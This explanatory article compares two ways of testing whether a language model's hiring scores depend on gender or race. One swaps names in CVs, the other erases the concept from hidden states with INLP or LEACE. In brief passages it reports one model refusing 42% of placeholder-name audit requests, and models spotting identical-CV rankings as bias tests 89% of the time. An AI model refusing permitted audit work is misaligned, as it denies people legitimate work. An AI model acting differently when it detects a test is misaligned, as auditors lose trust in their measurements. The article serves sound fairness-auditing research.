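# Editing a concept in the text versus removing it from hidden states: what each test reveals about a language model

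## What does it mean to change a concept in a text or in a model's hidden states?

A language model takes in text and computes an output, such as the next word, a label or a score. People who deploy these models often need to know whether the output depends on some concept. A concept here is a property of a text that people can name and label, such as the gender of the person it describes or the quality of the food in a restaurant review. Researchers test for this dependence either by changing the concept in the text and running the model again, or by leaving the text alone and removing the concept from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. Some researchers have used the second test in place of the first, although the two measure different things.

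The running example is recruitment, where employers increasingly use AI systems to screen applications. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) audited current models in a setup where the model receives a job description and a CV, and its answers are converted into a match score from 0 to 100. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, and a New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In 2018 Amazon was criticised for a screening tool that reportedly rated men's CVs above women's. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) recounts that the tool was not given the applicant's gender. It had learned from past hiring decisions and could distinguish men's CVs from women's by their wording, since men more often used words such as "executed" and "captured".

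Maria Keller, an imaginary applicant, wants a job as a data analyst. Her CV lists her name, six years of work and a degree in statistics. It also quotes a former manager ("she rebuilt our reporting system") and mentions that she coaches a women's volleyball team. A language model gives the CV 71 points. Does that score depend on Maria's gender?

### From the text to the score

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model first splits the CV into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector (in GPT-style models, only from earlier tokens),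 and a feedforward step transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which allows it to write a rating. Developers can instead train a small classifier on the hidden states to produce the rating directly.

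Attention moves information between positions, so information about gender spreads beyond the words in the CV that indicate it. The hidden state of the token "statistics", halfway down the page, may carry information from the name "Maria" at the top.

We can split a language model's computation in two at some layer, as *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) does. An encoder *h* turns the text *x* into hidden states *h*(*x*), and the rest of the model, *c*, turns those into the output score *c*(*h*(*x*)).

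Auditors usually use a probe to find gender in *h*(*x*), because they can't recognize it by looking at the numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from hidden states. To build one, an auditor runs several thousand CVs labeled by gender through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, trains the classifier on most of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing, the hidden states contain information about gender.

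Predicting a concept from the hidden states with a probe does not show whether the model's score depends on that concept. The auditor trains the probe after the model is finished, and the probe plays no part in computing the score. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

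### Why comparing men's and women's scores is not enough

Comparing the average scores of women's and men's CVs is simpler than changing the hidden states, but it does not measure how much the model uses gender. Suppose an employer recruits through two channels. A professional network supplies 80 men and 20 women, all with ten years of experience, and a graduate fair supplies 20 men and 80 women, all with two. The model gives 80 points for ten years and 60 for two, regardless of gender. The men average 76 and the women 64, a gap of 12 points even though the model does not use gender. If the model also added 12 points to every woman's score, the averages would be equal despite the large effect of gender.

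The recruiting channel in this example is a confounder, a variable that influences both the factor being tested (whether the CV is a man's or a woman's) and the outcome (the score, through experience). Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give a similar example of an online forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes. The icon may cause the difference, but users who choose it may also write more often about topics that the forum's wider audience likes less.

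An auditor could compare only similar CVs, but with real CVs this removes only some of the differences between groups. Parasurama and Sedoc took 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight US technology firms and paired each man's CV with a woman's that had the same degree level and broad field of study, similar skills and nearly the same years of experience. They then deleted names, gendered words and hobbies. A classifier could still separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, which means that, given a random CV from each group, it rated the woman's as more likely to be a woman's 82% of the time (guessing gives 50%). So two sets of CVs can match on every recorded qualification and still differ in many ways that might change a score.

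### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention solves this problem by setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to have. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to express the difference. E[score | gender = female] is the average score of the women's CVs, which also reflects any other traits that are correlated with gender. E[score | do(gender = female)] is the average after setting the gender to female in every CV, regardless of where the CV came from. In the two-channel example, with the model that scores experience alone, setting all 200 CVs to female gives an average of 70. Setting them all to male also gives 70, because the years of experience stay the same. The effect of gender is therefore zero, as it should be for this model.

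A small experiment in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) showed how widely evidence from correlations can differ from evidence from edits. The researchers trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. An explanation method based on correlations gave color an importance of 1.0. But when the researchers flipped the color of each bar and kept everything else the same, the classifier's predictions did not change, because it had learned to use only the orientation.

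A counterfactual applies the same idea to a single case. It describes what Maria's CV would have been, and what score it would have received, if the applicant had been a man and all else had been the same. With human decisions, nobody can observe both outcomes, since a forum post goes up with only one icon. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. With a model, an auditor can score as many versions of a CV as she likes, but someone still has to produce the second version, and it is not obvious what would be in it. A male Maria might coach a men's team, or might have taken a different degree.

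### The two experiments on one CV

For a text edit, the auditor records the score of 71, then changes "Maria" to "Martin", "she" to "he" and "women's volleyball" to "men's volleyball". She runs the same model on the new text. The text-edit effect is the difference between the two scores.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, edited text in this way using 60 real CVs converted to the standard Japanese format. They gave each CV twelve female and twelve male first names in turn, always with the surname Sato, and had five language models rate every version from 1 to 10. The versions with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. Blanking out the name eliminated nearly all of the difference. This is still a text edit rather than removal from the hidden states, because the model processes a different text.

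Noise and the choice of words to edit affect any such test. Ul Haq and colleagues scored unchanged CVs seven times and found that the scores varied with a standard deviation of about 4 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Luna and about 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing a male name to a female one moved the average by only about a quarter of a point in each model, which was not statistically significant. A single rerun of Maria's CV would therefore prove little. Editing only the name and pronouns also leaves other clues to gender in place. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models inferred gender from CVs without names, using only hobbies, volunteering and similar details, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.911 and 0.980.

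Removal keeps the CV as Maria wrote it:

1. The auditor runs many CVs of known gender through the model and records their hidden states at a chosen layer.
2. From these she works out an operation that strips away what a probe needs to predict gender, for instance by deleting the directions along which men's and women's CVs differ.
3. She runs the model on Maria's CV up to that layer and applies the operation to the hidden states.
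4. The remaining layers finish the computation from the altered hidden states, and she compares the new score with 71. The difference is the removal effect.

In the notation above, the text edit replaces *x* and removal replaces *h*(*x*), while *c* stays the same. The text edit measures how the score changes when a woman's CV is edited to describe a man. Removal compares the same CV with and without the information that lets a probe predict gender from the hidden states at this layer, which tests whether the rest of the computation uses that information.

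### How the two tests developed

The causal framing came to text from work on images. Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect as the difference in a classifier's average output between do(concept present) and do(concept absent). Changing only the concept is easy in images of colored bars but hard in photographs. To measure how gender affects a classifier that recognizes doctors, one would need to match each photograph of a male doctor with one of a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues proposed training a generative model to produce such pairs approximately.

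Removal began separately, in fairness research, where the aim was to change what a model does. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to keep race, gender and age from influencing decisions on hiring or loans. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, deletes the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing. They tested it on the task of predicting people's professions from about 393,000 short biographies. With hidden states from the language model BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the prediction was right, from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

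Two papers from 2020, both published in journals in 2021, used removal as a way of measuring. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) wanted to estimate the causal concept effect for text, and acknowledged that the natural method was to write counterfactual texts and compare predictions. Writing them by hand was slow and expensive, and the text generators of the time could not take an article about one politician, make it about another and keep everything else the same. So the researchers changed the hidden states instead. They trained a second copy of the encoder further until it no longer encoded the concept, while another training task preserved correlated concepts. They then checked the resulting estimates against sets of edited texts.

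Elazar and colleagues also noted that hidden states are easier to change than inputs, but they asked a different question, whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In BERT, a probe was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases begin, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. With that information deleted from its last layer, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

Good counterfactual text was still scarce when Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write it for *CEBaB*. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews, the crowdworkers changed one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Researchers could then use the same data to compare INLP, CausaLM and other methods of estimating a concept's effect. Most of these methods failed to beat a simple baseline.

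In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) found that a large language model could write the edited texts when given a prompt that named the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed. These texts yielded good estimates of the effects in CEBaB. This weakened the case for removing concepts from hidden states as a substitute for editing text, but not for using removal to answer Elazar and colleagues' question.

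## What does editing the text measure?

A text edit estimates the causal concept effect (CaCE). As Toker, Calderon and colleagues write it in *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models:

CaCE = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c′*)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)]

Here *X* is a text and *f* is the whole model. *C* is the concept, *c* is its value before the edit and *c′* is its value afterward (so *c* no longer stands for the model's later layers). As in the two-channel example, do(*C* = *c′*) sets the concept to *c′* in every text, and E averages the outputs. The CaCE of changing gender from female to male is therefore the average output with every CV set to male minus the average output with every CV set to female.

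Abraham and colleagues defined an individual version, the ICaCE, for a single text *x*:

ICaCE = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c′*), *U* = *u*] − *f*(*x*)

The condition *U* = *u* holds fixed everything else that shaped the text, such as Maria's way of writing. The formula still includes an average because many different texts could describe a male Maria. In practice, the auditor writes one of them, *x′*, and calculates *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*). Averaging these differences over many CVs estimates the CaCE.

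Suppose the model gives probabilities for "reject", "maybe" and "interview" instead of a score. The output is (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) for Maria's CV and (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) for the version about Martin. Subtracting the first from the second gives an ICaCE of (−0.05, −0.05, +0.10), so the edit makes an interview 10 percentage points more likely. Another applicant, Anna, goes from (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) to (0.25, 0.55, 0.20) when the auditor edits her CV in the same way. Her ICaCE is (+0.05, +0.05, −0.10). The average over the two women is zero in every entry, so the CaCE can be zero even when the edit has large effects on individual applicants.

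Both quantities are total effects: they include every route from the edited words to the output. The model might favor men's names directly. It might also treat "rebuilt our reporting system" as a more technical achievement when the pronoun is "he", or associate "Martin" with a different social class from "Maria". The text-edit effect combines these routes without showing how much each contributed.

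### Local and propagated edits

The formulas don't specify how much of the CV should change along with gender. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that the CaCE depends on the process assumed to generate the data. They also assumed that an experimenter can change one concept while leaving all the others alone, which is a substantive choice when the concepts are gender and career.

A local edit changes only the words that state the concept. For gender, it might change Maria to Martin in a CV but keep her degree, her six years of work and her manager's praise. A propagated edit also changes anything else that would be different because of gender. If Maria's first employer steered women away from technical jobs, Martin's CV would list a different first job.

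To write a propagated edit, someone has to specify what gender causes. Toker and colleagues did this for synthetic CVs with equations loosely inspired by US labor statistics. In these equations, gender affects a candidate's quality only through education and its consequences. The equation for education sums contributions from race, age group and random variation, adds 0.4 if the applicant is male, and rounds the result to a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). If Maria's contributions come to 1.4, she has level 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing her gender to male raises the sum to 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Further equations update work experience and certificates, and a language model writes the new CV.

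If a model gives 71 points for a bachelor's degree and 78 for a master's, regardless of gender, the local edit doesn't change Maria's score, while the propagated edit raises it by 7 points. If the model also gave every woman 7 extra points, the local edit would lower her score by 7 and the propagated edit would leave it unchanged.

These results are consistent because the two edits make different comparisons. The local edit compares Maria with an applicant who has the same record but a man's name. The propagated edit compares her with the applicant she would have been if she had gone through school and work as a man. Its effect includes what schools and past employers did, as well as how the model responds to the edited text.

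Audits that swap names use local edits. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) say that *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, changes a surface sign of how others perceive a person's race and gender, and that they do not claim to show what would have happened if the person's race or gender had been different.

Local edits are also easier to agree on, because two auditors who disagree about what gender causes would write different propagated edits. Auditors can't reliably leave these edits to a language model either. Toker and colleagues used a language model to edit CVs and compared the estimated effects with those from their own equations. When the model had to predict how a concept would alter the features it influences, the average error was 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.54 when they told it to keep every other feature fixed.

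A third contrast comes from editing the text so that it no longer mentions the concept. In a toy example from Abraham and colleagues, a four-star restaurant review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, while leaving the lobster out lowers it to three. This kind of edit can also help interpret a gap in hiring scores. If a model gives women 7.2, men 7.0 and applicants without a stated gender 7.0, the gap looks like a bonus for women rather than a penalty for men.

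Deleting the name from a CV may not delete the concept, since hobbies and volunteering can still reveal gender. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that ethnic and cultural background can also be recovered from CVs without names. It adds that this alone does not show that background affects hiring decisions.

### Name swaps in hiring

The name-swap audit comes from labor economics. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a larger experiment, published in 2022, in which they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap in callback rates of 1.6 percentage points.

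For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. They gave each of 14 models one profile at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone screen.

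GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with White names than for those with Black names. Of the 13 models released later, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

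| Model | Released | Yes only to the White name | Yes only to the Black name | Gap in points (+ favors White names) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
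| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that changes in post-training may explain it. The evidence for the later models is broad because they come from eight companies. But the study includes only one model from the earlier generation, so it cannot show that models from 2023 generally favored White names.

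The last column of the table shows the difference between the CaCE and the ICaCE in real data. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but it had almost no average gap because the changes went in both directions and nearly canceled out.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the names. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token, and treated the answers as deterministic. Models sometimes change their answers even at this setting, so measuring the effect of the names also requires repeated runs of unchanged CVs, like those of Ul Haq and colleagues.

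Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) included such a baseline in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs with names from eight groups defined by race and gender, and ran every version twice. The groups' average sentiment scores differed by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But two summaries of the same CV shared fewer words when the name changed than when the researchers reran the same version, so changing the name did affect individual summaries.

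The spread of scores across groups has to be compared with the spread that noise alone would produce across the same number of scores. Morla and colleagues found that an earlier draft of their study had not done this. They had divided the difference between the highest and lowest scores among six groups by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the range of two, so a ratio near that size would appear even if names had no effect on the scores.

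The form of the question also matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) swapped names in hiring, lending and triage cases and asked five recent models to rate, accept or rank the applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. Most of Gao and colleagues' later models showed a difference in the same direction, but this one was too small to be significant after correction. When the models ranked applicants, listing an applicant first in the question moved them up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

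Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often identify an obvious test as one. When a ranking contained four applications that differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighborhood, the models tied all four every time. Asked afterward what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applicants' qualifications also varied. A tie between visibly identical CVs is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat the same people in ordinary use. Submitting each version separately, as Gao and colleagues did, at least avoids showing the model what the auditor changed.

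### Hiding the name or telling the model to ignore it

Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested two remedies in their Japanese study, in which female names raised the average rating by 0.162 points out of 10. One was an instruction, in Japanese, to ignore the applicant's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell to 0.137 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

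The other remedy, a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder, removed nearly all of the gap (0.135 of 0.139 points in the statistical model for this comparison). The two versions of each CV differed only in the name, so hiding it made them identical, and any remaining gap could only be noise. This confirms that the filter caught every name, but not that real CVs by men and women, which differ in many other ways, would be treated equally without names.

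GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers left that model out of the comparison. Changing the stated gender to "not mentioned" can change how a model handles the text for reasons unrelated to gender.

### What does a name signal?

A name swap changes more than perceived race or gender. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 44,000 judgments of 600 names from about 4,000 people in the United States. Respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. The names signaled race imperfectly, since respondents identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71%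 of the time for names from other groups.

Language models make similar associations. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their benchmark, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their judgments of social class varied with race. Names can also suggest age. Hoffstedde and colleagues took names from data on children born between 2008 and 2022 and attached them to the CVs of people with professional careers.

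If a model gives lower scores to Black names, it may be reacting to race, presumed class, unfamiliar spelling or some mixture of these. A separate test of what the model associates with a name does not show which of these caused the lower scores. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may link a surname to an elite university without favoring that surname in a later decision.

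Swapping names is a reasonable test of whether a model would treat people with those names worse, because real applicants' names carry the same associations. It is weaker evidence that the model responds to race itself, since names have other associations too, even setting aside whether an experimenter can change race at all.

An auditor can narrow the possibilities by using several names per group, because with only one she cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name. She can also use Crabtree and colleagues' data to choose Black and White names that people associate with similar incomes and education. These names would be less typical of their groups, so the result might not apply to most applicants.

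Researchers can also state race and gender outright, but models may respond more carefully to an explicit label than to a hint. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tried both on medical cases. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found no significant difference in any of 1,386 comparisons between patients after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out differences of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The null result for opioid prescriptions is less reassuring because the evidence was less precise, and the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

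The opposite problem arises when a model fails to infer a trait from a cue in the text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested how often models inferred that a user was Black. When the cue was a name meant to signal that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 made the inference in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 4.7% to 11.2%. If a model does not make the inference, swapping the names may have no effect, even though the model would treat people differently if it inferred their race.

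### What the method needs and where it is difficult

An auditor needs only the model's outputs to measure a text-edit effect. Gao and colleagues tested models from eight companies through ordinary commercial interfaces, without seeing any hidden states. Regulators, customers and outside researchers, who often cannot inspect a model's internals, can therefore use the method. Most of the effort goes into running the model many times, with enough texts and names to distinguish a small effect from noise.

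A concept is easy to edit when a few words state it, and much harder when the whole text expresses it. To change the dialect of Maria's CV, an auditor would have to rewrite most of its sentences, which could also change how formal it sounds. Making her style more confident might turn "helped to build" into "built", which is a different claim about her work. Changing the topic of a text can leave almost nothing else unchanged.

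Language models can do the rewriting, but they also change things other than the concept being edited. Toker and colleagues warn that if a model writes both versions from scratch with random sampling, it often produces two different stories even when only one concept differs. They therefore turned sampling off and gave both versions the same template and background details. Even then, human readers could find only 84.7% of the intended concept values in the synthetic CVs, compared with all of them in the medical posts.

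A partial check is to have the same tool rewrite Maria's CV without changing the dialect, then score that version too. If her score moves just as much, the rewriting itself may explain the change. The check does not help when no rewrite can change the dialect without also changing other qualities of the text.

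## What does removing a concept from the hidden states measure?

Removal avoids the need for a second text. With *h* for the encoder and *c* once more for the rest of the model, the removal effect for a text *x* is

removal effect = *c*(*h′*(*x*)) − *c*(*h*(*x*))

Here *h′*(*x*) stands for the altered hidden states. If the model gives Maria's CV 71 points with the original hidden states and 69 with the altered ones, the removal effect is −2. This effect is specific to one text and one place in the model. It shows that, on Maria's CV, the later layers respond to whatever the auditor removed, which may include more than gender.

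Feder and colleagues called the average version the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE). For a model that outputs probabilities, it is

TReATE = Σ | E[*c*(*h*(*X*))] − E[*c*(*h′*(*X*))] |

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose removal changes Maria's probabilities of "reject", "maybe" and "interview" from (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) to (0.28, 0.44, 0.28), and Anna's from (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) to (0.22, 0.51, 0.27). As with the CaCE, the opposite changes cancel, so the formula gives zero. But when Feder and colleagues estimated TReATE from data, they added up the absolute changes for each text before averaging, which gives 0.06 here. With this estimate, opposite effects don't cancel. Random fluctuations don't cancel either, so they push it up.

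Taking absolute values discards the sign, but even a signed removal effect would not compare one value of the concept with another. As Feder and colleagues point out, the CaCE makes that comparison, whereas TReATE compares "concept present" with "concept absent". Ideally, two texts that differ only in the concept have the same hidden states after removal, so Maria's CV and Martin's would end up at the same point. The removal effect compares Maria's score with the score at that point, which represents neither a woman's CV nor a man's, so it does not show whether Martin would have scored higher.

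### Iterative nullspace projection

In detail, INLP works as follows:

1. The auditor trains a linear probe on the hidden states of labeled CVs. The probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" or "man" depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a vector *w*, which is a direction in the space of hidden states.
2. She subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along *w*. If *w* has length 1, the new state is *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. For example, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the total *w*·*h* is 2 and the new state is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total is now zero for this CV and for every other one, so the probe is useless.
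3. She trains a new probe on the altered states. It finds a second direction at right angles to the first, and she deletes that one too.
4. She stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common group. Elazar and colleagues stopped when accuracy on held-out data came within one percentage point of that level.

The deleted directions form a subspace. A single matrix *P* can then perform all the deletions at once, so that *h′* = *Ph*.

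One round of INLP is rarely enough because many directions carry some information about gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, where a linear probe could initially tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered the accuracy to 80.7%. Ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

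Removing a concept can require deleting most of a hidden state's dimensions. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states to remove the grammatical relations between words.

### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to remove a concept from hidden states in one step, so that linear probes can't detect it. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept.

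If women and men have the same average hidden state, no linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. Suppose a probe gives two women's CVs totals of +2 and −2, where a positive total means "woman". Under the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong predictions, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. Giving both CVs the average total, 0, would lower the average loss to 0.69. For any convex loss, meaning one whose graph curves upward, replacing the totals in a group with their average never increases the group's average loss. Because women and men have the same average hidden state, any linear probe also gives them the same average total. Replacing every total with that average therefore produces a constant guess that does at least as well as the probe.

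The result covers probes trained with convex losses, including the usual ones, but a straight cut can still separate the groups better than chance. Suppose three women's CVs lie at −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three men's at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, yet a cut at zero sorts four of the six correctly.

Many operations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance:

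*h′* = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

In this formula:

- *μ* is the average hidden state over all texts.
- *W* = (Σ^½)⁺ is a whitening matrix, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Whitening rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
- *P* is the projection onto the directions that are correlated with the concept after whitening. With *Z* for the concept labels and Σ*hZ* for the covariances between hidden states and labels, *P* = (*W*Σ*hZ*)(*W*Σ*hZ*)⁺.
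- The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists. *W*⁺ undoes the whitening.

LEACE centers and whitens a hidden state, picks out the part correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. When the concept divides the hidden states into two groups, LEACE moves every state parallel to the line between the two group averages.

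In a simplified example, each hidden state has two numbers, measured as deviations from *μ*. There are as many women as men. The women average (1, 0) and the men average (−1, 0). Both numbers have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The formula then replaces the first number with half of the second, so a CV at (3, 2) moves to (1, 2) and both group averages move to (0, 0). Deleting the first number would also make the averages equal, but it would move the CV further, to (0, 2), whereas LEACE keeps the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second.

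When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a probe could still predict the categories better than guessing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between group averages. The single projection blocked linear probes about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations.

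### Adversarial forgetting

INLP and LEACE leave the encoder as it is and alter its output. Adversarial forgetting, which Feder and colleagues used for CausaLM, trains a copy of the encoder further with this loss:

loss = BERT's original training losses + loss on the control concept − *λ* × loss on the concept to remove

To remove gender, the encoder was trained to make a small attached classifier fail while that classifier learned to predict gender. The number *λ* sets how strongly the encoder is trained to do this. A second classifier predicted race, the control concept, and the encoder learned to keep race predictable. Standard INLP and LEACE do not protect a control concept in this way, so they may also remove information about race if race is correlated with gender.

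Elazar and colleagues decided against this technique because it retrains the encoder, and they wanted to study the original model. Earlier tests had also shown that a newly trained classifier can often recover some of the information the technique was meant to remove.

### Keeping the rest of the model fixed or training a new classifier

Studies of removal differ in whether they retrain the classifier *c*. Elazar and colleagues kept it fixed, so their results describe how the existing model behaves when its hidden states are altered. Other researchers train a new classifier on *h′*(*X*), which tests how well a model could do the task without the concept.

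These designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose an employer mostly hired men with long experience, and a classifier trained on those decisions uses only gender. If an auditor removes gender and keeps the classifier fixed, its scores change. If she trains a new classifier without gender, it can learn to use experience and make nearly the same predictions, so comparing the two classifiers would show almost no effect even though the original used only gender.

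Feder and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each version of the hidden states in their experiments, although the formula for TReATE has the same *c* in both terms, which suggests a fixed classifier. The difference they measured therefore includes whatever the second classifier learned to use in place of the removed concept. To check how much of the difference came from the additional training alone, they also trained a copy of the encoder on the same texts without removing any concept.

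Belrose and colleagues tried both designs on the task of predicting professions from biographies. The original classifier was 79.3% accurate, and the gap between men and women in how often it predicted the right profession was 0.198. Removing gender from the hidden states without retraining the classifier lowered accuracy to 77.3% and the gap to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered hidden states raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of its reduction.

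This may be because linear erasure only equalizes averages over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that a probe may still recover gender within one profession, such as nursing, even if it fails on all the biographies together, so they trained each INLP probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when a yes-or-no attribute is correlated with a yes-or-no task label, no method can fully hide the attribute from linear probes both in the data as a whole and among cases with the same label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. In their chest X-ray experiment, a probe could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. They also note that LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the data used to fit it, so an auditor should test it on new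 texts.

### Where to remove the concept

The effect of removal also depends on the layer. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, and Elazar and colleagues tested it with the word visible and with it blanked out. Removing the word's part of speech reduced accuracy most at layer 11 of 12 when the word was visible, and around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was blanked out. Probe results did not predict this pattern, since probes could easily detect the part of speech at every layer when the word was visible.

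The removal method can also change the answer. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with visible words, the largest effect was at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. They found the INLP result hard to interpret because INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions.

A small effect at an early layer may only mean that later layers rebuilt the information. Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. The probes' accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without removal. When they removed part of speech from a later layer instead, accuracy was 17 to 46 points lower.

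Belrose and colleagues removed the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and applied LEACE at the first layer, passed the altered states to the second, and repeated this at each later layer. They fit the layers in order because each removal changes the hidden states that later layers receive. In Meta's LLaMA 30B, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions had no visible effect. A less precise linear method raised it to 3.16, but the researchers concluded that this method would have overstated the importance of parts of speech because it also damaged other information.

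Token position matters for a similar reason. An auditor might remove gender only from the last token of Maria's CV, where the model starts writing its rating. But the attention step in the next layer can copy gender back from the token "Maria". Removing gender from every token prevents this, but changes the model's computation more.

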